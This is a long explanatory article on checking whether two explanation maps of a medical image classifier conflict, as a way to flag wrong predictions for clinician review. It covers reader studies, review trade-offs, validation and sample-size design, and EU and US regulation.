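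A second signal can add the most when a network stays confident in its errors. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* compared three networks that outline liver tumours on scans. In cases where the outline was completely wrong, two of the networks had a mean highest probability between 0.41 and 0.46, low enough for a confidence rule to catch. The transformer's was about 0.98, so a confidence rule would have missed those cases.

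The transformer's errors were also visible in where it predicted tumour. On one of the two test collections, it placed a median of 24.5% of its predicted tumour volume outside the liver, compared with 0.3% for the other two networks. Software that outlines the liver could detect this from the prediction alone. A classifier returns only a label and a score, so a similar test would have to use an explanation map, as enrichment does. That test failed in the chest study because the wrong predictions also had most of their highlighting inside the chest.

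## What clinicians do with a flag

A flag on a wrong prediction helps the patient only if the reviewer then corrects the error. The reviewer may instead confirm the wrong diagnosis, and after a false alarm may overturn a correct one. A check that flags 40% of errors will therefore remove fewer than 40% of them and may add new ones.

### The net benefit of a review

Let $r$ be the chance that a review corrects a flagged error, and $q$ the chance that it overturns a flagged prediction that was right. With $N$ predictions, an error rate $e$, a catch rate $c$ and a false alarm rate $f$, the net benefit is

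$$B = N\big(c\,e\,r - f(1-e)\,q\big) - kT$$

Here $T$ is the number of hours the reviews take, and $k$ is the number of diagnoses the clinic could have corrected per hour of other work. If a clinician reads every image anyway, $r$ and $q$ should include only changes that would not have happened without the flag. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) similarly measures the value of explanations as the average difference in people's accuracy with and without them.

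The hypothetical clinic described earlier has 20 flagged errors and 271 false alarms in 1,000 images. If its reviewers corrected half of the flagged errors and overturned 3% of the correct predictions that were flagged, they would fix ten diagnoses and make about eight others wrong, a net gain of about two for nearly ten hours of work. If they overturned 4% instead, they would make about 11 wrong, and the clinic would be better off without the check. To break even, without counting review time, reviewers must be nearly 14 times as likely to change a flagged prediction that is wrong as one that is right. A clinic could also weight corrections and new errors differently, since a missed melanoma usually does more harm than an unnecessary biopsy.

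If the reviewer's diagnosis replaces the model's, review improves accuracy only when the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the flagged cases. In this example the model is right on 93% of them, because most flags are false alarms. Under the malaria rule that flags crops with fewer than two supporting maps, the model is right on 79% of flagged crops.

### Thirty-five neurosurgeons

None of the reader studies described below gave clinicians a conflict flag. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations, but describes no clinical trial of such a flag. The values of $r$ and $q$ are therefore unknown, but studies of ordinary explanation maps give some idea of how readily clinicians change their minds.

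For *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues recruited 35 neurosurgeons and trainees in Canada. Each read up to 25 brain scans and decided whether the tumour was a glioblastoma or a lower-grade glioma. They answered three times for each scan: first on their own, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing a SmoothGrad map. Jin and colleagues had chosen SmoothGrad from 16 explanation methods because it was the most faithful to the network.

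The surgeons averaged 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer, and 88.5% when they also saw the map. The first increase was statistically significant (p = 0.002) and the second was not (p = 0.35). The AI alone scored 88.0%, so the surgeons using the AI were about as accurate as the AI by itself. Because the steps always came in the same order, any gain from looking at the scan again would also count as a gain from the AI or the map.

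The published totals show what happened to each kind of decision when the map appeared:

| Position after seeing the AI's answer | Decisions | Changed after seeing the map (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon and AI both wrong | 47 | 3, to the right answer |
| Surgeon right, AI wrong | 42 | 2, to the wrong answer |
| Surgeon wrong, AI right | 58 | 6, to the right answer |
| Surgeon and AI both right | 612 | 2, to the wrong answer |

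Surgeons changed only 13 of 759 decisions after seeing the map. Four of these changes were wrong (the 31% mentioned earlier, with a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 58%). After seeing the AI's answer alone, they changed 44 decisions, eight of them wrongly (18%). The difference between 31% and 18% is too uncertain to show that maps lead to a higher share of wrong changes than predictions alone.

The top and bottom rows give rough values for $r$ and $q$. The surgeons corrected 3 of the 47 errors they shared with the AI, or 6%, and abandoned 2 of 612 right answers, or 0.3%. With these values, the hypothetical clinic would gain about 0.4 right diagnoses per 1,000 images, or one for every 25 hours of review. This estimate depends on only five changed answers, and the AI was wrong on only three of the 25 scans. An explicit warning might raise both $r$ and $q$ by making reviewers more willing to change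 their answers than a map that appears with every scan does.

Jin and colleagues think the maps failed because they included no reasons or descriptions of clinical features that could help a doctor recognise a wrong prediction. The surgeons also disagreed about the maps. They rated from 0 to 10 how well each map matched their own judgment, and the ratings for each map had a standard deviation between 2.4 and 3.0.

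### A biased model and its heatmaps

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanation maps protect clinicians from a biased model. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants reviewed descriptions and chest radiographs of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each participant assessed two patients without AI and six with it, and for three of those six the predictions came from a deliberately biased model. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to see explanation maps as well.

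| What clinicians saw | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0%, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with maps | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with maps | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss caused by the biased model, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. That interval includes both no protection and recovery of more than half the loss, but excludes full recovery.

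The maps gave clinicians a fair chance to notice the problem. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the University of Michigan's medical centre, Malcom and Smith describe a model that rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. Its maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. In an example on the university's e-HAIL site, the map marked areas outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Many may not have known what to look for. According to the trade news site Healthcare Dive, nearly 67% of the participants were unaware that models could be systematically biased.

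A conflict check might well not have flagged these patients, as in the chest drain example. If it had, the clinician would still have needed to understand that the highlighted bone was a reason to doubt the diagnosis. The larger of two experiments on this point had a result consistent with Jabbour's. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that, among 92 radiologists who made 2,760 decisions on mammograms, neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced over-reliance on wrong AI suggestions. The researchers had drawn those explanations by hand, so the failure was not due to poor explanation software.

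### Differences between clinicians

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. The participants assessed 65 images in each of three stages, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and then with an explanation that compared parts of the image with parts of training images. Their mean error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation. The second drop was not significant, and averages can hide large differences between individuals.

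Some participants did worse with explanations than without. One agreed with 49% of the model's estimates before seeing explanations and with 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with every estimate in both stages. Age, experience and prior opinion of AI did not predict who would benefit, although ten participants are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Those who benefited tended to say afterwards that the explanations had helped.

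For a conflict flag, this means that values of $r$ and $q$ from a few volunteers may not apply to their colleagues. The study also shows how a review can do harm when the model is better than the reviewer. The model's own mean error was 9.4 days, so participants who replaced its estimate with their own would usually have made the result worse. (Estimating age by eye is not part of a sonographer's normal training.)

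In practice, clinicians may not respond to a flag at all. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a deployment in which 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps for chest radiographs of patients with possible COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

### When explanations conflict

In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), a study outside medicine, participants judged claims using two explanations, one about the content and one about social evidence such as the speaker's credibility. When the two conflicted, most participants leaned towards one. A few felt stuck, and one reported being less confident and still not knowing the answer. A clinician with two conflicting maps could react either way. If the clinician's first impression is wrong,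 choosing the map that fits it would leave the wrong diagnosis in place.

*Dissenting Explanations* (2023) aimed to reduce over-reliance by using disagreement. Its participants judged whether online reviews were real or deceptive. Some saw only a model's prediction, and others also saw an explanation supporting it. Another group saw the prediction, the supporting explanation, and a second model's opposite prediction with its own explanation. The second model gives the user an alternative answer to consider, whereas the two maps in a conflict check explain the same diagnosis.

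The closest medical equivalent is a "judicial" design by Cabitza and colleagues, which presents evidence both for and against a diagnosis. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that, in a test with ten clinicians, the design improved accuracy and helped them judge when to trust the AI. Of the six studies that explicitly tested safety, only two, including this one, had positive results, while two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. The judicial design suggests that a flag would be more useful if it came with a competing diagnosis, such as the classifier's second choice and a map for it.

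### False alarms and attention

Clinicians who receive many irrelevant alerts may begin to ignore them all, a problem known as alert fatigue. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of these alerts and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of them. Many overrides are sensible because the alert does not apply to the patient, but dismissing alerts can become a habit.

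A conflict flag with low precision would encourage that habit. In the hypothetical clinic, a reviewer who dismissed every flag without looking would be right 93% of the time. Both $r$ and $q$ would then be zero, so the flags would neither help nor spoil right diagnoses, but the clinic might still rely on the review as a safeguard. None of the 51 studies in the systematic review examined whether clinicians tire of explanations over time.

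A reviewer who takes each flag seriously has more to read and think about. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) covers 31 studies, typically with fewer than 25 clinicians each. Explanations generally increased trust and diagnostic confidence, but they often increased mental load too. More confidence may not be an advantage when a flag is meant to make the clinician doubt a prediction.

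### Ways to present the flag

**Showing both maps** lets the clinician look for the cause of the conflict. If one map marks a staining artefact and the other marks a parasite, the clinician can examine both places. But a conflict caused by map resolution would look just as serious, and more detail can make decisions worse. In a breast cancer diagnosis study with 28 clinicians, accuracy fell as the explanations became more detailed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates the study as having a low risk of bias.

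A warning alone takes less time to read and does not expose the clinician to a misleading map. But it does not show where to look, so the clinician may repeat the first reading and reach the same conclusion.

With either display, the clinician may take the absence of a flag as proof that the prediction is right. In the hypothetical clinic, 30 of the 709 unflagged predictions are wrong, or 4.2%, compared with 5% of all predictions, so a missing flag should provide very little reassurance. Suppose clinicians would find 25 of the model's 50 errors without the check. With it, they look harder at flagged cases and find 12 of the 20 errors there (60%), but relax on unflagged cases and find only 12 of the 30 (40%). They now find 24 errors in total, one fewer than before, so the check has made the clinic slightly less safe. The skin-lesion prototype can also display an agreement score beside the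 diagnosis, and a high score could strengthen this false reassurance.

**Hiding the model's answer until the reader has decided** protects the first reading from the model's influence. It also lets disagreement between the reader and the model serve as another warning. In the neurosurgeon study, surgeons initially disagreed with the AI in 144 of 759 decisions, and the AI was wrong in 50 of these. As a flag for AI errors, this disagreement would have had a catch rate of 56%, a false alarm rate of 14% and a flag precision of 35%. All three rates are better than the malaria rule's, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

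This design requires a full reading of every image, so the software saves no time. The reader can also defer to the model when it is wrong. In eight decisions, a neurosurgeon who had been right switched to the AI's wrong answer. In another 39, the surgeon and the AI were both wrong from the start, so their agreement gave no warning. A conflict flag would be most useful in cases like these, but it is unknown how many shared errors it would catch.

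**Sending the case to a second reader** does not depend on the first clinician's willingness to reconsider. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* tested a related arrangement for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The AI read each chest X-ray first and passed the ones it was uncertain about to physicians. This was more accurate than either the AI or the physicians alone, because physicians did better than the AI on those X-rays. A conflict flag would select different cases, so a clinic would have to check that its readers are more accurate than the model on them.

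Having a second specialist review a flagged case delays the result and takes up that specialist's time. A specialist who knows the software flagged the case may also expect to find an error and overturn a correct diagnosis. Hiding both the flag and the first diagnosis would reduce this risk, but the clinic would then need a rule for settling disagreements between the two specialists.

### The dispute over explanations for individual patients

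Some critics doubt that clinicians should use explanations of single predictions at all. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that current methods are unlikely to produce trust, transparency or protection from bias in decisions about individual patients. A heatmap shows which region influenced the model's prediction but not what in that region mattered, so the clinician has to guess. Ghassemi and her colleagues instead recommend thorough validation of the model on data from its original setting and elsewhere, a recommendation that Nicolson and colleagues also quote. They caution against requiring explanations for clinical use.

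Supporters reply that accuracy figures can hide a model's reliance on the wrong evidence. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from many recorded variables. A closer look showed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor of imminent death. If visiting habits changed, the model could misjudge a patient's chances, and staff might act too late or treat unnecessarily. Clinicians are well placed to recognise that such a variable is a poor basis for a prognosis. The neurosurgeons were also more likely to ask for an explanation when they disagreed with the AI, though two thirds wanted one for fewer than 30% of the scans.

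The priest example is a good argument for inspecting a model before use, which the critics do not oppose. It does not show that a doctor at the bedside would notice the problem from one patient's explanation, and the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues gives reason to doubt that they would. The critics currently have the stronger case about heatmaps that clinicians must interpret by themselves. The positive result for explanations that give evidence for and against a diagnosis suggests that other kinds of explanation may do better, but the study was very small.

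A conflict check avoids part of the criticism because software compares the two explanation maps and gives the clinician a yes-or-no signal. A clinic can validate that signal like any other diagnostic test. The criticism applies again when the clinician opens a flagged case and has to work out what, if anything, is wrong with the diagnosis.

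## Testing the check before clinical use

None of the conflict checks described so far has had a full clinical validation. Validation should start with stored images, which need only computing time and labels, so that researchers can reject a worthless check before it takes up any clinician's time. Chapagai and colleagues provide a good model for this first stage, although they scored each explanation map separately instead of comparing two, and did not run a reader study.

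### Stating the claim and fixing the design

The developer first writes down what the flag should achieve and what happens when it appears. For a retinal screening clinic, the developer might claim that the check will flag at most 10% of the photographs and at least 30% of the wrongly graded ones, and that a second ophthalmologist will read every flagged photograph. Testing could show any part of this claim to be false. A claim that the flag marks unreliable explanations would need a different test.

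The reviewer also needs instructions for when the explanations conflict. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* advises clinicians to consult the validation data, report the discrepancy to the vendor or informatics team, and judge the case independently of both maps. The review advises against choosing the explanation that matches clinical intuition, because this introduces confirmation bias.

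Next, the developer fixes the version of the classifier, the two explanation methods and their settings, the agreement score and the cut-off. Chapagai and colleagues specified three hypotheses before their analysis and labelled everything they added later as exploratory. A team that had not done this could have reported only the result for the DenseNet in Hanoi, the one combination of network and site where enrichment was clearly informative.

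The design also needs a rule for cases that the software cannot score. The chest outlines failed a quality check on 270 of the 21,834 NIH test radiographs, and Chapagai and colleagues left those out of the enrichment analysis. A clinic still has to diagnose such patients, so it must decide whether an unscored case counts as flagged. The computing environment matters too, because tiny rounding differences changed 0.18% of the vision transformer's decisions when Chapagai and colleagues moved it from their training set-up to their analysis set-up.

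### Separating the data

Two images of one patient share the same anatomy and often the same scanner and disease. If one image is used to set the cut-off and the other to test the check, the check may look better than it is. The developer should therefore keep all of a patient's images in either the cut-off data or the test data.

Chapagai and colleagues held out 20% of the NIH patients for testing. They generated 50 random splits by patient and kept the one in which the 14 findings were most evenly distributed between training and test data. They used only the labels to choose the split, so the choice could not favour one error detector over another.

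The cases used to set the cut-off must be excluded from the final count, so Chapagai and colleagues fitted and evaluated their error detectors on different halves of the NIH test patients. A cut-off set at the highest agreement score among nine known errors necessarily catches all nine, but it would catch only 90% of new errors on average.

### Comparing with confidence

The developer then compares two rules for choosing the same number of cases for review, one using confidence alone and the other using both confidence and conflict. The comparison depends only on the errors that one rule finds and the other misses. Suppose the combined rule finds eight errors that the confidence rule misses, and the confidence rule finds four that the combined rule misses. If the rules were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 39% of the time, so a net gain of four errors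 would not justify adding the second explanation.

The classifier's confidence is a modest but useful baseline for judging the check. When Chapagai and colleagues kept only the more confident half of the positive calls, the share that was wrong fell at every site, by 6 to 14 percentage points.

### How many cases the test needs

The precision of the catch rate depends on the number of wrong predictions, because correct ones contribute nothing to it. For an expected catch rate $c$ and a 95% confidence interval that extends a distance $d$ on either side, the number of wrong predictions required is about

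$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,c(1-c)}{d^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.4 \times 0.6}{0.1^2} \approx 92$$

for a catch rate near 40% and a margin of 10 points. If the classifier is wrong in 5% of cases, the developer needs about 1,850 cases to find 92 errors. Cases used to set the cut-off come on top of these.

This calculation assumes that each error is independent of the others. Repeated crops or images from one patient break that assumption. If a staining artefact spoils a blood smear, the classifier may get several crops wrong for the same reason, and the check may flag all of them or none. Four such errors provide little more information than one. The usual correction multiplies the required number by

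$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the average number of errors from each patient who has any, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their flags. With four errors per patient and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9, and the 92 errors become 175.

The developer needs many more cases to show that combining conflict with confidence catches more errors than confidence alone. Suppose the combined rule has a catch rate five percentage points higher than confidence alone, and the two rules disagree on 15% of the errors. The developer then needs about 470 errors for an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual 5% significance level.

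| Aim | Wrong predictions | Cases at a 5% error rate | Cases at a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate to within 10 points | 92 | 1,850 | 9,200 |
| The same, with four related errors per patient | 175 | 3,500 | 17,500 |
| Catch rate to within 5 points | 369 | 7,400 | 36,900 |
| Five-point gain over confidence | 470 | 9,400 | 47,000 |

All these cases need a reliable diagnosis, including the unflagged ones. The hypothetical clinic described earlier had 291 flagged and 709 unflagged images. If it checked only the flagged images, it would find 20 errors and miss the other 30. Also checking a random tenth of the unflagged images would take less work than checking them all, but it would find only about three more errors, so the estimated catch rate could range from about 20% to 75%.

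### A second hospital and a silent run

The developer next runs the check at another hospital with every setting unchanged. Results obtained after local re-tuning should be reported separately, because they no longer test the original settings. One hospital is not enough, since the relation between maps and errors can reverse, as it did in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that if developers use explanation-based checks at all, they must use labelled cases from each site to estimate how the checks relate to correctness.

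If the check passes, the hospital can run it silently, which means the software scores live cases as they arrive but nobody treating the patients sees the flags. Stored collections are more uniform than live cases. The Hanoi collection contains only adults, and Chapagai and colleagues used only frontal views from Stanford. A live system may also receive side views, radiographs of children and repeated exposures.

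A clinic that reads 1,000 images a month would collect 1,850 cases in just under two months and would then have to wait for the diagnoses. If clinicians can see the classifier's answer during the silent run, their diagnoses are not an independent standard. Biopsy results, follow-up, or diagnoses from readers who have not seen the classifier's output are better standards.

### Reader study and trial

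A silent run can measure the catch rate, but not whether reviewers correct the errors. To measure that, researchers need to compare three groups of reviewers: those who see conflict flags, those who see no flags, and those who see the same number of flags based on the classifier's confidence. A fourth group with randomly placed flags would show how much of any benefit comes simply from asking people to look again.

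If a review has about a one-half chance of correcting a flagged error, researchers need about 96 independent readings of flagged errors to estimate that chance to within 10 percentage points. At the hypothetical clinic's rate of 20 flagged errors per 1,000 images, that would take 4,800 images. A reader study can use fewer images by including extra errors, but flags would then be right more often than in the clinic, and readers might learn to take them more seriously.

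A randomised trial at the normal error rate avoids this problem. It can also show whether clinicians still respond to flags after several months. Randomising clinicians is safer than randomising patients, because a clinician who sees flags for some patients may become more or less careful with the others. Each clinician's decisions then form a cluster, so the trial needs more cases, for the same reason that a study with repeated images does.

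### What to report

Several checklists cover parts of this process. Chapagai and colleagues followed the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM). STARD-AI is for studies of diagnostic accuracy, TRIPOD+AI for prediction models, DECIDE-AI for early use with live patients, and CONSORT-AI for randomised trials. Standards for explanations are much less developed. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a survey of 490 deep-learning radiology studies published between 2016 and early 2021. Of these, 179 included explanations, and only one formally measured their quality.

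The closest published criterion is "informative plausibility", one of five requirements for explanations in clinical use proposed in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022). It requires an explanation to look reasonable when the prediction is right and unreasonable when the prediction is wrong. The other four requirements are that an explanation be understandable, relevant to the clinical decision, truthful about the model, and quick enough for the task. Jin and colleagues recommend testing informative plausibility by correlating a measure of plausibility with the correctness of the predictions. A developer could test the agreement score the same way, by correlating it with correctness. None of the 16 heatmap methods that Jin and colleagues evaluated was adequate on truthfulness or informative plausibility.

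The main result of testing a conflict check is a two-by-two table of flagged and unflagged predictions, right and wrong, from which readers can calculate all the rates. Studies should report it separately for false positives and missed findings, since the score can rise with one kind of error and fall with the other. Separate tables by disease, hospital and scanner type are also useful. For example, mammography models trained on one manufacturer's images have learned features of the equipment.

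Small groups make these breakdowns imprecise. Only 16 of the Stanford radiographs show pneumothorax. Even if a network missed all 16, an estimated catch rate near 40% would be uncertain by about 24 percentage points either way. Missing records can also prevent a breakdown. The Hanoi data give the patient's age for only 468 of 3,000 radiographs and sex for 1,254, so the developer of a check could not examine most patients by age or sex.

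The report should also include:

- the share of flags that change when the software runs again on the same images;
- the computing time per case on the hospital's own equipment, including the slowest cases;
- the number of cases that the software could not score;
- the number of confident errors that the check left unflagged.

Suppose 30 of 92 errors have confidence too high for a confidence rule to flag, and the disagreement check flags six of those 30. The other 24 would reach the clinician without warning, and the developer should examine each one to look for a common cause, such as a shortcut that both explanation maps highlight.

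### When to reject the check or switch it off

A developer should reject the check if any of these results occurs:

- the confidence interval for the catch rate minus the false alarm rate includes zero;
- adding conflict to confidence finds no more errors at the same review rate;
- low agreement goes with errors at one hospital and with correct predictions at another;
- repeated runs change so many flags that the review depends largely on chance;
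- reviewers spoil as many diagnoses as they correct.

The malaria rule that flags crops with fewer than two supporting maps would pass the first test. Its catch rate is about 11 percentage points higher than its false alarm rate, with an interval of roughly 7 to 16 points that does not account for similar crops. But a clinic could not use the rule because it needs a box drawn by an annotator.

After deployment, the review rate is the easiest quantity to monitor because it requires no diagnoses. If a clinic expects to review 10% of cases and reads 200 images a week, chance alone should rarely push the weekly rate below 4% or above 16%. A rate beyond either limit warrants an investigation.

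An overall average can hide changes in individual findings. For the DenseNet, median enrichment over all positive calls was almost the same at Stanford as at NIH (a difference of −0.010). When Chapagai and colleagues looked at findings separately, the maps at Stanford were less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings, and enrichment for an enlarged heart was lower by 0.230. The overall median did not show this shift because the mix of findings differed between the two sites. Agreement scores could behave the same way, so a clinic should track them by finding. A shift alone does not show that the diagnoses have become less reliable, because its direction depended on the finding and the network.

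The clinic needs to keep checking diagnoses in flagged cases and in a random sample of unflagged ones. If errors become about as common in unflagged cases as in flagged ones, the flag no longer helps find errors and the clinic should switch it off. It should also do so if reviewers dismiss nearly every flag or begin to overturn more correct diagnoses than wrong ones. An update to the classifier, the explanation software or the scanner is a reason to suspend the flags until the check has passed again on stored cases.

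### EU and US rules

No EU or US rule discussed here requires comparing two explanations. The EU's AI Act does require human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 14 of the Act mentions "interpretation tools and methods" only as an example of what can help with interpretation. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text.

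A conflict check could be part of human oversight, but it could also increase automation bias if clinicians treat an unflagged prediction as safe. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective. A reader study would be more informative than a document confirming that the check exists.

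Providers must also supply instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists the required contents, including the system's accuracy, its oversight measures and, "where applicable", its capacity to provide information that explains the output. A provider that relied on a conflict check for oversight would therefore have to describe it. The instructions must also cover any changes that the provider planned at the first conformity assessment, the official examination before sale, so providers that expect hospitals to re-tune the cut-off should plan for it from the start.

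These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. According to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the dates are now:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Most amendments take effect |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission acts that may limit duplicate duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification |
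| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

Other devices already on the market before August 2028 come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly from that date onward. It is unclear whether adding a conflict check would count as such a change. The duties may also change, because the Commission may limit parts of Articles 13 and 14 where device law already gives equivalent protection.

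The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that legislators rejected a proposal to take medical devices out of the part of the AI Act whose requirements apply directly. They postponed these requirements because the necessary standards, guidance and assessment bodies were not ready. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess medical devices, says that manufacturers will go through a single assessment covering both the AI Act and device law.

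EU law does not give patients a general right to an explanation of an AI-assisted diagnosis. The right described on the European Commission's *Article 86* page covers only systems listed in Annex III, so it does not apply to a classifier that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* adds that EU data protection law should not be read as creating a universal right to an explanation either.

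In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical image analysis software as a device. According to the same review, an exemption for some clinical decision support does not apply to such software, however transparent it is. The FDA and the Canadian and British regulators jointly published principles on machine learning in 2021 and on transparency in 2024. These non-binding principles encourage manufacturers to tell users about performance, limitations, data and monitoring, and to explain how the model works where appropriate.
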